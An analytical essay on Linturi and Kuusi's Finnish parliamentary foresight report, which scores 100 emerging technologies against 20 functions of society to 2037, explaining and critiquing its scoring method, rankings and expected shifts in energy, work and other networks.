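# Linturi and Kuusi's "Societal Transformation 2018–2037": a Finnish parliamentary forecast of 100 radical technologies

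## What the report is and why a parliament commissioned it

*Societal transformation 2018–2037*, by Risto Linturi and Osmo Kuusi, is a study of emerging technology commissioned and published by the Committee for the Future, a standing committee of the Finnish Parliament. Linturi and Kuusi sorted new technology from every field into 100 groups and divided society's activities into 20 basic functions, such as passenger transport, health care and energy supply. They then judged how far each group could change each function by 2037. The Finnish original came out in April 2018 and the English translation in 2019. The report uses Finland as its example, so its full title ends with "case Finland", but they looked for technology worldwide and chose functions that would fit a typical Western society.

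The book has 568 pages in Finnish and 485 in English. It begins with the committee's own report and findings, followed by the method, the functions and the technologies. Linturi and Kuusi supplied about 1,600 links to news of scientific and technical advances as evidence for the 100 technologies. They also drew up 100 legislative objectives, changes to law or administration that would make the technologies easier to adopt.

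Parliament's summary, which an outside index reproduces in its entry for Linturi and Kuusi (2018), *Societal Transformations 2018 to 2037*, also gives a count of 2,000 applications or social impacts. That is one judgement for each pairing of the 100 technologies with 20 functions, including many pairings in which the authors found no effect. In slides from 18 April, Linturi (2018) showed part of the sheet for 3D printing of biological material. Five of the 14 functions on the slide have a score of zero, including energy, whose line is blank.

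Sources disagree on the number of new professions. Parliament's page for the English edition and Linturi's slides give 200, while the summary in the index gives 250. No official page explains the difference, but such counts can easily become inconsistent. Under a heading for five emerging professions, Linturi's draft sheet on energy lists eight job titles, including solar-panel cleaner and recycler of energy scrap.

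Linturi is a futurist who has led technology projects and directed a programme on radical innovations for Aalto University. Kuusi is an adjunct professor of futures and innovation studies there, and has worked for the committee as scientific adviser or project researcher since 1999. The fullest account of their method is a later journal article, *Radical Technology Inquirer* (2022), by Linturi, Höyssä and colleagues. According to its statement of contributions, Linturi gathered the material, put the method into working form and was the sole or lead author of the reports, while Kuusi contributed to some of them.

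### The committee and its reasons

Parliament set up the Committee for the Future as a temporary body in 1993 and later made it permanent, as Kuusi (2013) records in *Tulevaisuuden radikaalit teknologiset ratkaisut*, a preliminary study for the project. The committee gives statements to other committees on government reports and the annual budget. It also considers the long-term effects of social and technical change. According to the Parliament of Finland (2018), it deals with technology by commissioning foresight research. Its subjects for the 2015–2018 term included "radical technologies".

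Ville Vähämäki, a member of parliament, chaired the committee's section on radical technologies and later the steering group for the 2018 report. In his foreword to Linturi's *Technological change 2013–2016* (2016), he argued that the committee needs a tool for anticipating technology because doing so is one of its assigned duties. If parliament and the ministries know which technologies will probably advance fast, he wrote, they can prepare laws and research funding ahead of time. He added that adopting a new technology means scrapping some rules and adjusting others, and that doing this systematically requires going through each technology in each area of life.

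Linturi and colleagues cover all technology and all of society in one study, despite the apparent risk of superficiality, because they argue that the technology that disrupts a sector often comes from outside it. Mobile phone makers gave lithium batteries their early push, and only later did the batteries become credible for cars, then for power grid storage. Vehicle automation likewise began in the IT industry. A forecaster who watched only transport would have noticed both late. The consequences also cross sectors. Cars that spend less time parked, need charging and can store electricity for the grid concern city planners and energy regulators as much as transport officials. The study spans 20 years because laws and public investments take about that long to plan and carry out.

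Most of the available explanation of the method comes from people with a stake in it. The committee funded the method's development, and Vähämäki and Maria Höyssä, the committee's senior adviser since 2017, are co-authors of the 2022 article. The article discloses these ties. It states that the committee asked for a method combining social and technical aspects and commented on the basic design, but did not influence the data collection or analysis.

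### From the 2013 report to the 2018 report

The work began in 2012, when Kuusi surveyed how international organisations forecast technology. In September 2013 the committee published *Suomen sata uutta mahdollisuutta*, by Linturi, Kuusi and Toni Ahlqvist of VTT, Finland's state technical research centre. It was the first report to use the committee's method, the Radical Technology Inquirer (RTI). Kuusi and Anna-Leena Vasamo, a doctoral student, then translated and updated the book as *100 opportunities for Finland and the world* (2015), by Linturi, Kuusi and Ahlqvist, leaving out most of the conclusions specific to Finland. In a 2016 follow-up, Linturi checked how the technologies had advanced and listed faults in the method. The second full report came out in 2018, and the committee has continued the series into 2026, according to the *Radical Technology Inquirer* page of EPTA, the European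 network of parliamentary technology assessment bodies.

The committee numbers its publications by year, and the number does not always match the year of issue:

| Report | Finnish edition | English edition |
|---|---|---|
| First full report | 6/2013 | 11/2014 (issued 2015) |
| Follow-up | 1/2016 | 2/2016 |
| Second full report | 1/2018 | 10/2018 (issued 2019) |

The 2013 report, which looked ahead to 2030, was partly meant to identify potential exports. It rated each technology on 25 indicators. Twenty were effects on areas of society, and the other five were maturity, scientific promise, worldwide research and development, Finnish competence, and Finnish access to the relevant markets. A technology could therefore rank higher because Finnish companies were well placed to sell it.

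For 2018 the committee dropped the export part and instead consulted trade unions, ministries and research institutes. Those consultations produced the legislative objectives and the new professions. Linturi and Kuusi also replaced the separate ratings for science and market activity with a single seven-step maturity scale that takes research funding and commercial interest into account. The two rankings therefore measure different things, and a technology's rise or fall between them may be due as much to the new method as to events.

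Linturi's own criticism in 2016 prompted another change. The first report had named each area of society after the change expected in it, such as "Automation of passenger vehicle traffic" or "Virtualisation of retail trade and services". Some readers found these headings misleading, understandably, since they combined a permanent need with a prediction about it. Linturi also found the descriptions too thin to guide the scoring, which depended too much on what each evaluator understood and remembered. He proposed neutral headings and a fixed scheme for describing what keeps each area as it is. The first heading in the 2018 report is "Passenger transport".

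The evidence base also grew. About 600 people had registered for the project's Facebook discussion by the time of the first report, and up to 2,600 took part in the run-up to the second. Linturi and Kuusi picked the final 1,600 links from suggestions by 213 of them. Nearly all of these contributors were Finns, because the group works in Finnish, and only 26 were women. Their links lead to some 400 sources around the world, almost entirely in English. Linturi and colleagues regard the crowd as a remedy for the narrow view of a small team, but a group with so few women and non-Finns is only a partial remedy.

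### Technologies, networks and regimes

The report's basic unit is the *anticipated radical technology*, a group of technical solutions that could perform the same function or remove the same obstacle. "Autonomous cars and trucks" is one such group, whichever sensors and software work best. Solar panels and fuel cells both produce electricity but face different obstacles, so the report puts them in separate groups. A group can also contain another. For example, a driverless car needs a real-time 3D model of its surroundings, but the report also lists this kind of modelling separately because robots and other machines can use it too.

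To make the list, a technology needed a recent research breakthrough or clear signs of spreading in the market, a function that could be mature and influential by 2037, and effects that people could recognise from reliable news or in workshops. Linturi and Kuusi chose exactly 100 technologies because that number was easy to communicate, and they found that it also let them place almost every piece of evidence in a group that made sense. Because the report defines a technology by its result, the failure of one company or design is little evidence of whether the forecast was right, and Linturi and Kuusi accept that their method cannot pick the winning solution within a group.

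The other side consists of 20 *value-producing networks*. Each network is made up of everyone involved in fulfilling one function of society, and has a goal and a set of values for judging how well that goal is met. In passenger transport, the goal is to move people from one place to another, and the values are comfort, safety, cost and freedom of choice. One organisation can belong to several networks. A hospital, for example, provides housing, food, security and logistics as well as health care.

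Linturi started from an intuitive list and compared it with industrial classifications and Yellow Pages-style directories. He assigned each type of organisation to the goal it mainly serves, such as churches to meaning in life, until no type was left over. Linturi and Kuusi also compared the result with the eight dimensions of well-being from the commission on measuring economic performance and social progress, led by the economist Joseph Stiglitz. They call the procedure creative rather than formal, which seems fair. Another team could well have ended up with 15 or 30 networks.

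Each network contains two *regimes*, or ways of reaching the same goal. The *dominant regime* is the established way, with its technology, rules, industries and habits. In passenger transport, it consists of private cars with drivers and public transport. The *challenger regime* is the rival way that new technologies could make possible, in this case driverless transport that people buy as a service. The "20 regimes" in the report's title are therefore 20 networks with two regimes each, or 40 in all.

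Electric cars show why a regime is more than a technology. They would suit a driverless fleet, and Linturi and colleagues count them as support for the challenger regime. But they have also become more compatible with the standards, infrastructure and regulations of ordinary motoring, so a driver can switch to one without changing much else. Rising sales of electric cars are therefore weak evidence that people are giving up private cars for driverless services.

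Linturi and Kuusi assume that both regimes will exist side by side by 2037, so the challenger column is not a picture of Finland in that year. They speak of a transformation only when the challenger becomes the dominant regime, and they do not set a date for this in each network. The expert workshops agreed on what the challenger would look like for most networks, but for food they found more than one credible candidate, including fully robotic farming in the countryside. Linturi and Kuusi chose local production, with urban farming and robotic cooking, because it departs more clearly from present practice. This is a sensible way to show the range of possible change, but it does not mean that local food is the likelier outcome.

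### What the authors took from Frank Geels

The word "regime" comes from Frank W. Geels's theory of technological transitions, the multi-level perspective. In his theory, a regime is a set of rules that keeps an established system stable, such as shared beliefs, skills, users' habits, regulations and binding contracts. Innovations start in small niches and gradually link up until they can challenge the regime. Unlike a simple adoption curve, the theory accounts for how a better device can go unadopted for years while laws, infrastructure and business interests favour the old one.

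Linturi took seven headings for describing a regime from Geels: technology, user practices, symbolic meanings, infrastructure, industry structure, regulation, and technical knowledge. He applied them to Finland in his draft sheet on energy. Finnish consumers are used to effortless electricity from the socket and dislike investing in their own equipment. Energy carries political symbolism that is "not always rational". The country has a national transmission grid and regional distribution networks, strict rules separate the grid from the producers, and technical skill is good except in electric cars. Most of these conditions would remain even if solar panels became very cheap, so the sheet also includes legislative objectives, such as allowing small local grids to operate separately from the main one.

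Linturi and Kuusi changed Geels's theory in several ways. Geels's regime is the established system, which niche innovations challenge. Linturi and Kuusi also described a regime for the challengers, a full picture of a rival system that in 2018 existed only among pioneers. They used the theory to anticipate change rather than explain it, and applied it to every function of society at once, where earlier forward-looking studies had mostly covered energy or transport alone. In his preface to the report, Vähämäki called it, to his knowledge, the most extensive practical application of the regime model in the world, and he may well be right about its breadth. His suggestion that the report had to some extent improved on Geels's model is harder to accept, because Linturi and Kuusi achieved that breadth by cutting much of what the theory does well.

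Linturi and colleagues cut the detailed story of how niche innovations meet, combine and enter existing systems. They argue that nobody can trace this 20 years ahead because the structures in question do not exist yet, so they describe each technology only by its maturity, the obstacle it removes, and the interest and funding it attracts. They concede that this method gives a beginning and an end with no path between them, so it cannot show how an early choice might close off later ones. Geels had named the influence of one regime on another as a promising and neglected subject, which the report covers only in part. It assesses each technology against all 20 networks but leaves out indirect effects between networks. If virtual-reality glasses led people to spend more time on immaterial goods and so order fewer physical ones, the freight network would shrink, but the freight scores would not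 include this effect.

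## How the 100 technologies were scored and which came first

The ranking began with news reports shared in the project's Facebook group. Each discussion had to start with a link to a report of a new breakthrough, or of a major advance in an older technology, that could radically affect at least one value-producing network. In the run-up to the 2018 report, the group opened 40 to 60 discussions a month, according to Linturi and colleagues, and each brought in one to three useful links. Launch slides on the Parliament of Finland's website show part of the log, including the name of the member who suggested each link. Its entries from 2016 include an AI program that beat an expert pilot in simulated air combat, a "robot lawyer" for traffic tickets with a 64% success rate, and a forecast that solar power would grow sixfold by 2030.

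Linturi and Kuusi often chose popular science and technology sites over the original papers for their 1,600 links, because readers could open and understand them. They checked facts where they thought it necessary, and used business news to find out who was funding the work. They then sorted the links into ten broad groups and split these into the 100 technologies, with a 101st category for leftovers. They adjusted the boundaries between technologies as evidence came in. For example, they split "Big data", a single technology in 2013, into several in 2018, because they thought most of the untapped potential now lay in processing data rather than collecting it.

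The choice of links directly affects the scores. A technology gets zero for any network where the authors have no tangible evidence of an effect, so anything the group overlooks can lower its score. In his 2016 follow-up, Linturi found that the group had missed some advances in the technologies it was meant to track, and that no one was following the news in some fast-moving fields. The group also missed services that grow by adding users, because these make the news only once they are already important. He concluded that crowdsourcing needs support from analysis and expert surveys. The 2022 article expresses more confidence in constant monitoring of science news, which it credits with catching breakthroughs that nobody expected. Monitoring is a good way to catch surprises, but it helps less with neglected topics, since a member still has to find a story interesting enough to post.

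### Maturity levels and impact scores

Linturi and Kuusi gave each technology one of seven maturity levels:

| Level | State of the technology |
|---|---|
| 1 | A research team has shown in a theoretical model that the principle works |
| 2 | Laboratory tests support the model |
| 3 | A laboratory prototype works, but production cost or durability may still be a problem |
| 4 | A working prototype meets the requirements for commercial production |
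| 5 | Well-funded companies compete to develop a production version, or one is nearly ready |
| 6 | Customers are receiving products in growing numbers, and prices should fall considerably |
| 7 | Competing products are on sale and demand is rising |

Most levels also set conditions on funding and motivation. Level 2, for example, requires funded research groups and clear academic interest. Linturi and Kuusi thought NASA's technology readiness scale paid too little attention to funding and market interest, so they did not simply adopt it.

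Linturi and colleagues gave each technology a single level, a simplification they list among the method's limitations. Augmented-reality glasses, which overlay digital images on the wearer's view, were close to maturity for remote maintenance work but much less mature for entertainment, where they were expensive and bulky and lacked applications. The authors say they lacked the resources to set a level for each network. They add that money spent on developing a technology for one use generally also brings its other uses closer, which is reasonable for components such as batteries but less so where each use needs its own product.

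For the impact scores, the two authors wrote a short statement about each pairing of a technology and a network where they saw an effect. Speech recognition, for example, could let a delivery robot talk to customers and act as a shop, and this earned it 3 points for freight. The 2022 article gives these criteria:

| Points | Effect once the technology matures | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Concrete benefits make it worth using | None in money or time |
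| 3 | Tangible effect on the network's goal | €2–20 or 1–10 hours per person a year |
| 5 | Significant effect on the goal | €20–200 or 10–100 hours per person a year |
| 10 | One possible way to enable the challenger regime | More than €200 per person a year, or a weekly effect on the daily life of at least one person in ten |
| 20 | A necessary, irreplaceable part of the challenger regime | The same as for 10 points |

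The money figures are averages for the developed world, whereas the 2018 report used totals suited to the Finnish economy. Time and money count equally, and Linturi and Kuusi used whichever gave the higher score. For robotic legs that let a person climb stairs, they could estimate either the economic value or how many people would use the legs in 2037 and for how many hours each.

The scores measure the size of an effect, whether it is welcome or not. Power lasers and ray guns get a point for freight because they could disrupt traffic efficiently, and automated road repair by 3D printing also gets one. Of the 100 technologies, 70 have at least one point for freight, and many of these links are weak.

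The ranking depends heavily on the steps between scores. Between 3 and 5 points, the money threshold rises tenfold but the score less than doubles. A technology worth €20 per person in each of two networks can therefore collect 6 points, while one worth €200 in a single network may get only 5. The step from 10 to 20 depends on whether the challenger regime could manage without the technology, not on money, so it also depends on which challenger Linturi and Kuusi chose to describe. For food, the other serious candidate was robotic farming in the countryside, where a technology essential to urban farming might be merely useful.

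Experts then reviewed the work in 12 workshops. Finnish innovation organisations had independently invited the 88 participants, 42 of whom were women, a far better gender balance than among the contributors of links. Two workshops examined the overall structure and ten went through the individual networks. The authors then settled the final scores. The ten workshops had a lot to review, about 200 scores each if they divided the networks evenly. Linturi and colleagues mention several improvements to the definitions of the networks at this stage, but don't say how many scores changed.

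### The calculation and the top 25

A technology's total score is the sum of its 20 impact scores, multiplied by its maturity level. Neural networks and deep learning, the software technique behind most modern AI, have four scores of 20, seven of 10, seven of 5 and two of 3. These add up to 191. Multiplying by a maturity level of 5 gives a total of 955, out of a theoretical maximum of 2,800.

| Rank | Technology | Maturity level | Impact sum | Total score |
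|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neural networks and deep learning | 5 | 191 | 955 |
| 2 | Autonomous cars and trucks | 5 | 134 | 670 |
| 3 | Environment scanning and positioning | 7 | 93 | 651 |
| 4 | AI performing local work on global basis | 4 | 159 | 636 |
| 5 | DNA reading and writing | 7 | 90 | 630 |
| 6 | Rapid development of photovoltaics (solar panels) | 7 | 84 | 588 |
| 7 | Commercial platforms for sharing economy | 6 | 97 | 582 |
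| 8 | Speech recognition, synthesis and interpreting | 6 | 93 | 558 |
| 9 | Real-time 3D modelling of environment | 6 | 90 | 540 |
| 10 | Material scanner (hyperspectral camera) | 5 | 103 | 515 |

Neural networks are the only technology in the top 25 with points in every network. Their four scores of 20 are for automation of work, work and income, acquiring information, and power structures. The other leading AI entry, "AI performing local work on global basis", scores 20 for remote impact (acting on things from a distance), proficiency and its proof (roughly, education and qualifications), and power structures. Despite its name, it gets only 5 for automation of work and 5 for work and income. Linturi and Kuusi may have felt that neural networks already accounted for those changes. If so, the two entries' scores are not really independent.

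The next 15 technologies have totals from 497 to 360. Batteries, 3D printing of goods, virtual-reality glasses, growth in computing power, and drones hold places 11 to 15. Cheap devices for analysing one's own body come next, followed by chatbots, online trade (including trade between machines), cloud computing, and the internet of things. The last five are indoor and robotic farming, face and emotion recognition, augmented-reality glasses, AI platforms such as those for pattern recognition, and global wireless broadband. Most of the top 25 are digital, and few besides DNA technology and the body analysers are medical.

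Linturi and colleagues explain this preference for general-purpose technology by comparing cloud computing with the prevention and cure of dementia. Cloud computing has no score of 20 and only one of 10, but it scores between 1 and 5 in each of 13 other networks, for an impact sum of 57. Dementia treatment scores 20 for health care, 10 for existential meaning and a few smaller amounts, for a sum of 44. Modest usefulness in many areas therefore outscores a decisive effect on one of the most feared diseases. Multiplying these sums by maturity level, 7 for cloud computing and 3 for dementia treatment, gives totals of 399 and 132. Most of this threefold difference comes from maturity, since the impact sums differ by only 13 points.

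The launch slides also list ten "wide-impact" technologies: solar energy, autonomous robots, virtual reality, pattern recognition, the sharing economy, indoor farming, DNA technology, nanomaterials, quantum-level information technology, and robotic manufacturing. This list is separate from the top ten in the ranking. Its entries are broad themes without scores, which the report divides into smaller parts, according to a note on the slide. Autonomous robots, for instance, include driverless cars and drones, which have separate places in the ranking. Neural networks are not named on the list, and the production of nanomaterials, which the report scores separately, is not in the top 25.

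### How much the ranking depends on the method

The maturity multiplier changes the ranking considerably. If the technologies were ranked by impact alone, AI performing local work (159) would pass driverless vehicles (134) to take second place. Among the 25 technologies on the slide, growth in computing power would rise from 14th to fourth and the internet of things from 20th to sixth, while batteries would fall from 11th to 21st. Technologies outside the 25 might also move up.

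There is a case for discounting less mature technologies, since each maturity level makes a technology more likely to overcome its remaining obstacles. The total then resembles an expected value, with maturity standing in for probability. But the levels only put stages of development in order. Their definitions don't imply that a product at level 6 is twice as likely to succeed as a prototype at level 3, as the multiplication assumes. The rule also gives early science almost no chance of a high rank. To beat the 25th entry, a technology at level 1 would need an impact sum above 360, out of a possible 400, and one at level 3 would need more than 120, which only three of the top 25 have. All 25 are at level 4 or higher. This seems a serious drawback, because Linturi and colleagues recommend the method for its attention to weak signals of emerging technology.

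Linturi and Kuusi say they designed the scoring with the internet of 1993 in mind. It was immature and not obviously critical to any one function of society, but they would probably have given it 1 to 5 points in most networks, and they expect this breadth would have earned it a high total. However, with 3 points in every network and maturity level 4, the internet would have scored 240, well outside the 2018 top 25. Even 5 points in every network would have given it only 400, one point more than cloud computing.

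The ranking also depends on how the report divides society. It treats passenger transport and freight as separate networks, so a technology that is essential to driverless vehicles can score 20 points twice. Driverless vehicles, environment scanning and real-time 3D modelling all do so, and in effect this one expected change has put all three in the top ten. If transport were a single network, and each technology kept the higher of its two scores, driverless vehicles would fall to fourth place with 570 points, behind DNA technology and AI performing local work. Environment scanning would fall from third to eighth. Linturi defended equal weights in 2016, arguing that the team had split the largest areas until all 20 were important and had scored each technology by its effect on society as a whole. He also suggested that an expert panel test the weights for the next edition, but the 2018 formula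 still simply adds the scores.

Neural networks would still come first with one transport network, without the multiplier, or at maturity level 4. The places below are much less secure. If driverless vehicles had scored 10 points instead of 20 in just one network, their total would have fallen to 620 and their rank from second to fifth. Linturi and colleagues accept that single scores may be inaccurate and call the order "merely indicative", but argue that systematic scoring is still good enough to compare the technologies with one another. That holds for comparing the top of the list with the bottom, but not for treating sixth place as meaningfully better than eighth.

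### Two scorers and a blurred boundary

All of these numbers come from two people, which Linturi and colleagues name as the method's first limitation. They argue that a score of 5 has to mean the same thing in health care as in freight, but a separate panel for each network would apply its own standard, and no experts know every sector well enough to correct for this without spending an unrealistic amount of time. This is a good argument for having the same people score everything, but it does not explain why the two scorers could not work independently first and publish how far they differed, or ask another pair to repeat a sample. The 2022 article describes the study as replicable in principle but reports no such test.

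The article also rejects handing the work to AI, on the grounds that AI would be weak at understanding social needs, let alone imagining new ways to meet them. But *Societal transformations 2026* (Björkroth, Linturi and colleagues, 2026) later renewed the method with generative AI, and one of its two goals was to test how far AI can support the whole process.

A repeat scoring would have been especially useful for indirect effects, such as that of virtual-reality glasses on freight. Linturi and Kuusi leave these effects out because they do nothing for the network's own goal, since the glasses do not help anyone move goods. They also argue that nobody could cover all of society without such simplifications. But indoor and robotic farming, one of their own examples, seems to break the rule. It gets 5 points for freight because food logistics will "completely transform" once cultivation moves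 into cities and factories. This change in the food network alters the demand for transport, much as the glasses do. If Linturi and Kuusi find the rule hard to apply consistently, indirect effects are probably left out unevenly across the 2,000 scores, and there is no simple way to correct for this.

### The check of the 2013 ranking

The best evidence for the method is a check that Linturi made of the first report. In 2016 he rated how far each of the 100 technologies from 2013 had advanced, with up to five plus signs, and averaged the ratings for each quarter of the old ranking:

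| Rank in 2013 | Average rate of progress by 2016 |
|---|---|
| 1–25 | 3.64 |
| 26–50 | 3.36 |
| 51–75 | 3.00 |
| 76–100 | 2.76 |

Average progress was faster in each higher quarter of the ranking. Eighteen of the top 25 technologies had advanced significantly, and the top quarter contained as many fast-moving technologies as the other three combined. The gap between the top and bottom quarters grew slightly when Linturi removed the ratings for Finnish expertise and export channels. If the ranking were unrelated to progress, the four averages would fall in this order only one time in 24, so the result is some evidence of a connection.

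It is unclear how much weight the follow-up's ratings deserve. Linturi wrote the follow-up and had been the lead author of the ranking, and his two co-authors from 2013, Kuusi and Ahlqvist, sat in the steering group. The ratings drew on experts' assessments of links, most of which came from the project's own Facebook group, whose members may well have posted more about the technologies that the report had made famous. Some ratings also look generous in hindsight. Augmented-reality glasses received the full five plus signs, as a product on the threshold of a very broad market breakthrough, but two years later Linturi and Kuusi placed them only at maturity level 5.

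Linturi conceded that the result was in a way unsurprising, because the model already counts investment and technical readiness, and well-funded technologies tend to advance. He still thought it "neither obvious nor trivial", and suggested that technologies with many uses have other routes to success if one is blocked. Linturi and colleagues gave a similar explanation in 2022 but noted that nobody had tested it. The check also covers only three years of a forecast that ran to 2030. It measures how fast technologies matured rather than whether they changed society, and a technology can mature fully without displacing the dominant regime.

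In *The Radical Technology Inquirer (RTI) tool for technology anticipation and evaluation*, Vasamo (2015) analysed the validity of the 2013 version. Her assessment does little to fill the gap, because she had helped to translate and edit that version's English edition and took her quality criteria from Kuusi.

Linturi and colleagues also compared the 2013 and 2018 scores. For each network, they added up the values of all 100 technologies in each year and took ten times the logarithm of the ratio between the two totals. Passenger transport comes first with 6.7, which means its total grew nearly fivefold if the logarithm is base 10. Redressing disabilities comes last with 0.8, or growth of about 20%. The researchers read the figures as a sign of where the challenger regimes were advancing fastest, and they consider the results comparable enough at the level of whole networks. The order may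 well be roughly right, but the method changed between the two reports, which makes the size of the growth hard to interpret.

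## What the report expected to change in Finland by 2037

Linturi and Kuusi expected several of the 100 technologies to each affect organisations and everyday life more by 2037 than the internet and smartphones have. They also found that the challenger regimes were maturing quickly. They warned that such rapid change in social and economic structures could bring a crisis and start a new Kondratiev cycle.

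The comparison with the internet is a separate judgement by Linturi and Kuusi and does not follow from the scores. The internet and smartphones long ago passed the thresholds of time and money for a top score, and the scale has no higher score for something that outdoes them.

A Kondratiev cycle, named after the Soviet economist Nikolai Kondratiev, is a proposed wave of economic growth and decline that lasts roughly 40 to 60 years. Supporters usually link each wave to a group of new technologies, such as railways or electricity. There have been only about five waves since industrialisation began, so the evidence for a regular cycle is weak, and many economists doubt that it exists. It is also unclear whether the crisis comes before or after the transformation. In the 2018 summary, rapid transformation causes the crisis, but Linturi and colleagues later cited research on long cycles in which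 a major political, military or economic crisis comes before each transformation. A government can try to cushion a crisis that new technology causes, but if the crisis comes first, the government has to deal with it before the technology has brought much benefit.

The breadth of the expected change surprised and alarmed Linturi and Kuusi. Many of the 20 developments were hypothetical when the work began, but by 2016 key technologies had matured in every network, and by 2018 they could describe a plausible challenger for each. They asked whether much of the car industry would collapse because it adapted too slowly, and whether schools could retrain people as fast as skills went out of date. Their surprise is weaker evidence of broad change than it seems, because their method requires a challenger regime for every network.

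### The 20 shifts

| Network | Dominant regime | Challenger regime |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger transport | Private cars with drivers, public transport | Driverless transport as a service |
| Freight | Vehicles with drivers, repetitive automated loading | Driverless transport, smart loading robots |
| Manufacturing of goods | Centralised mass production | Local robotic production of individual items |
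| Food | Farming, food industry, distribution chains | Urban farming, local robotic cooking |
| Energy supply | Centralised and fossil sources, peaking plants | Renewable, decentralised sources and storage |
| Materials | Mining, energy-heavy processing | Circular economy, renewable materials |
| Built environment | Traditional construction and maintenance | Robotic construction and maintenance |
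| Exchange | Brands, shops, hierarchies | Online trade, reputation, trade between peers |
| Remote impact | Telephone, television, internet, social media | Virtual and augmented reality, avatars, remote control |
| Automation of work | Centralised automation, machines steered by people | Decentralised robots using AI and crowdsourcing |
| Work and income | Specialised, salaried jobs | Cooperation, self-sufficiency, very small businesses |
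| Health care | Health care system, general recommendations | Self-diagnosis, health games, individual nutrition |
| Redressing disabilities | Institutional and family care, cheap aids | Robots, AI, avatars, artificial organs |
| Acquiring information | Certified research, reports, news | AI, crowdsourcing, personal instruments |
| Proficiency and its proof | Schools, qualifications, learning on the job | Independent learning, AI, demonstrations of skill |
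| Producing experiences | Mass entertainment, tourism | Games, shared virtual reality, AI |
| Safety and security | Material safety, social security | Individual and crowdsourced security |
| Collaboration and trust | Guarantees from authorities and brands | Trust between peers through platforms and transparency |
| Existential meaning | Work, position, social network | Achievements, likes, participation, communities |
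| Power structures | Regional and opaque power | Decisions organised by subject, independent of place |

Most of the challengers combine automation, decentralisation and trust between peers. *Towards a Better Future* (Linturi, 2021) restates the 20 visions more briefly, which makes the connection easier to follow. Large factories have the advantage in making long series of identical goods. Flexible robots and 3D printers make short series cheaper, so a local workshop can compete wherever customers will pay for an individual fit or a short delivery. For example, a shop could print spectacle frames to fit the customer's face. Robots that can load and sort single parcels would make transporting a craftsman's goods almost as cheap as transporting bulk goods is now. Buyers would need some way to judge thousands of small sellers, which is why platforms and ratings are important.

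Automation can also centralise an industry. Driverless transport would replace a huge number of individually owned cars with fleets run from service centres, and Linturi warned that a few companies could dominate the market. In freight, the big online retailers have the strongest motive to build robotic delivery, and small producers may gain little if the retailers keep their systems closed. Even local 3D printing shops could become branches of a global chain that controls the designs. Linturi thought regulation could prevent this. If so, decentralisation in these networks depends more on competition policy than on progress in robotics.

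The 20 shifts also depend on one another. Urban farming under lamps, for instance, needs cheap solar and wind power, so a delay in the energy shift would hold back the food shift as well. Robotic delivery needs buildings with standard lockers and a public charging network.

### The timetable

Linturi and Kuusi set no dated stages between 2018 and 2037. The closest they have to a timetable is in the 2021 study, where Linturi gave the visions about 10 years to reach early operation and 20 years to affect society broadly. Counted from 2018, that means early operation in around 2028 and broad effects in the late 2030s. He added that radical technologies rarely mature enough in one decade to have a wide impact.

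Linturi and colleagues expected the old and new regimes to still coexist in 2037, and wrote that the shift between them can be gradual or come in bursts. Investors usually change their behaviour before consumers do, so a transformation may look well advanced to someone who studies investment while it is hardly visible in daily life.

The article supports its 20-year horizon with research by Pezzoni and colleagues, who found that new technological ideas seem to realise much of their potential within 20 years of the first patent. But the 100 technologies were not all at the first-patent stage in 2018. Some were theoretical principles and others were already on sale, so a single horizon is bound to be too short for some and longer than others need.

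Outside events can also change the pace of transformation. In a comparison of the 2013 and 2018 scores, education ranked 19th out of 20 for growth in the promise of its technologies, and energy ranked 17th. While the article was under review, the pandemic forced schools into distance learning, and the crisis in Ukraine appeared to speed up the change in energy. A footnote mentions both events, but they matter for the whole forecast because news about technology had given little sign that these two networks were about to move.

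### Energy as an example

Linturi's launch slides include a draft sheet on energy that shows how a shift leads to proposals for laws and jobs. Finland consumed 361 terawatt-hours of energy in 2016. Industry used 45% of it, heating 25% and transport 16%. The dominant regime consists of traditional centralised sources, power plants that adjust their output to demand, and the distribution grid. Its challenger consists of renewable sources, decentralised production, energy storage and electric transport. Linturi judges both mainly by production cost, social acceptance and security of supply.

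He also listed the values behind each side. Independence, concern for nature and a willingness to experiment favour the challenger, while regional equality, existing power structures and the idea of the grid as a right favour the established system. So does an "export mantra", presumably the habit of justifying energy policy by the needs of exporters. Regional equality could favour either side, though. On another slide he rated the energy shift as very good for regional equality, and sparsely populated areas have plenty of room for solar panels. But if many users leave the grid, its fixed costs fall on those who remain, who may include remote villages.

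The key technologies on the sheet are cheap solar power, synthetic fuels with fuel cells, and batteries with electric transport. Finland would need more than solar panels and batteries because it has so little sunlight in winter, when demand for heating is highest. Linturi did not expect batteries to suit long-term storage. In his 2021 account, northern countries would store heat or use surplus electricity to make fuel from water and carbon dioxide. Fuel cells and small turbines would then turn the fuel into heat and electricity. For the fuel option to work, the capital cost of a small fuel plant has to fall to a fraction of the value of its annual output. This requirement seems to be the weakest part of the vision for Finland.

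Linturi and Kuusi wanted 100 legislative objectives and 100 new professions, which works out at five of each per network. The draft sheet has these five legislative objectives for energy:

- allow people to sell electricity to one another, and create a "roaming" interface, which would presumably let customers use their contract away from home;
- allow small local grids to operate separately from the main grid;
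- permit power generation with kites, which may count as aircraft;
- make energy storage part of the transmission grid, with a short period for writing off the investment;
- regulate fuel cells and the storage of liquid fuels.

The storage objective addresses a legal difficulty. The law separates grid companies from electricity producers, and a battery is hard to place in either group because it takes power from the grid and later supplies it. The last objective addresses one of the two risks on the sheet, the storage of fuel in people's homes. None of the five objectives addresses the other risk, that owners will have to write down the value of existing plants and networks.

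The new professions are local-energy installer, solar-panel cleaner, remote energy controller, storage forecaster, fuel-cell dealer, fuel distributor, off-grid inspector and recycler of energy scrap. Most involve installing, selling or maintaining equipment. This fits Linturi's later argument that decentralised energy needs more labour than the present system and that the skills are fairly easy to learn. The list is more useful as a guide to new tasks than to employment, because the sheet has no estimate of how many people each job would employ, and software could plausibly do the forecasting and remote control.

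### Work, automation and power

Some of the highest AI scores are in automation of work, work and income, and power structures. One of Linturi's launch slides rates all 20 shifts against ten aims of society, with up to three plus signs and three minus signs for each. The slide has no key, but the signs presumably stand for possible benefits and harms. These are the ratings for the three networks:

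| Aim | Automation of work | Work and income | Power structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource efficiency | +++/−− | ++/−− | ++/− |
| Labour productivity | +++/−− | +++/−− | ++/− |
| Balance of trade and services | ++/−−− | ++/−− | +/−−− |
| Income gaps and unemployment | ++/−−− | +++/−− | +/−− |
| Well-being and health | ++/− | ++/−− | +++/−−− |
| Cohesion and meaning | +/−− | +++/−− | +++/−−− |
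| Sustainable development | +/−− | ++/− | +++/−−− |
| Regional equality | +++/− | ++/−− | ++/−− |
| Efficiency of administration | ++/− | +/−−− | +++/−−− |
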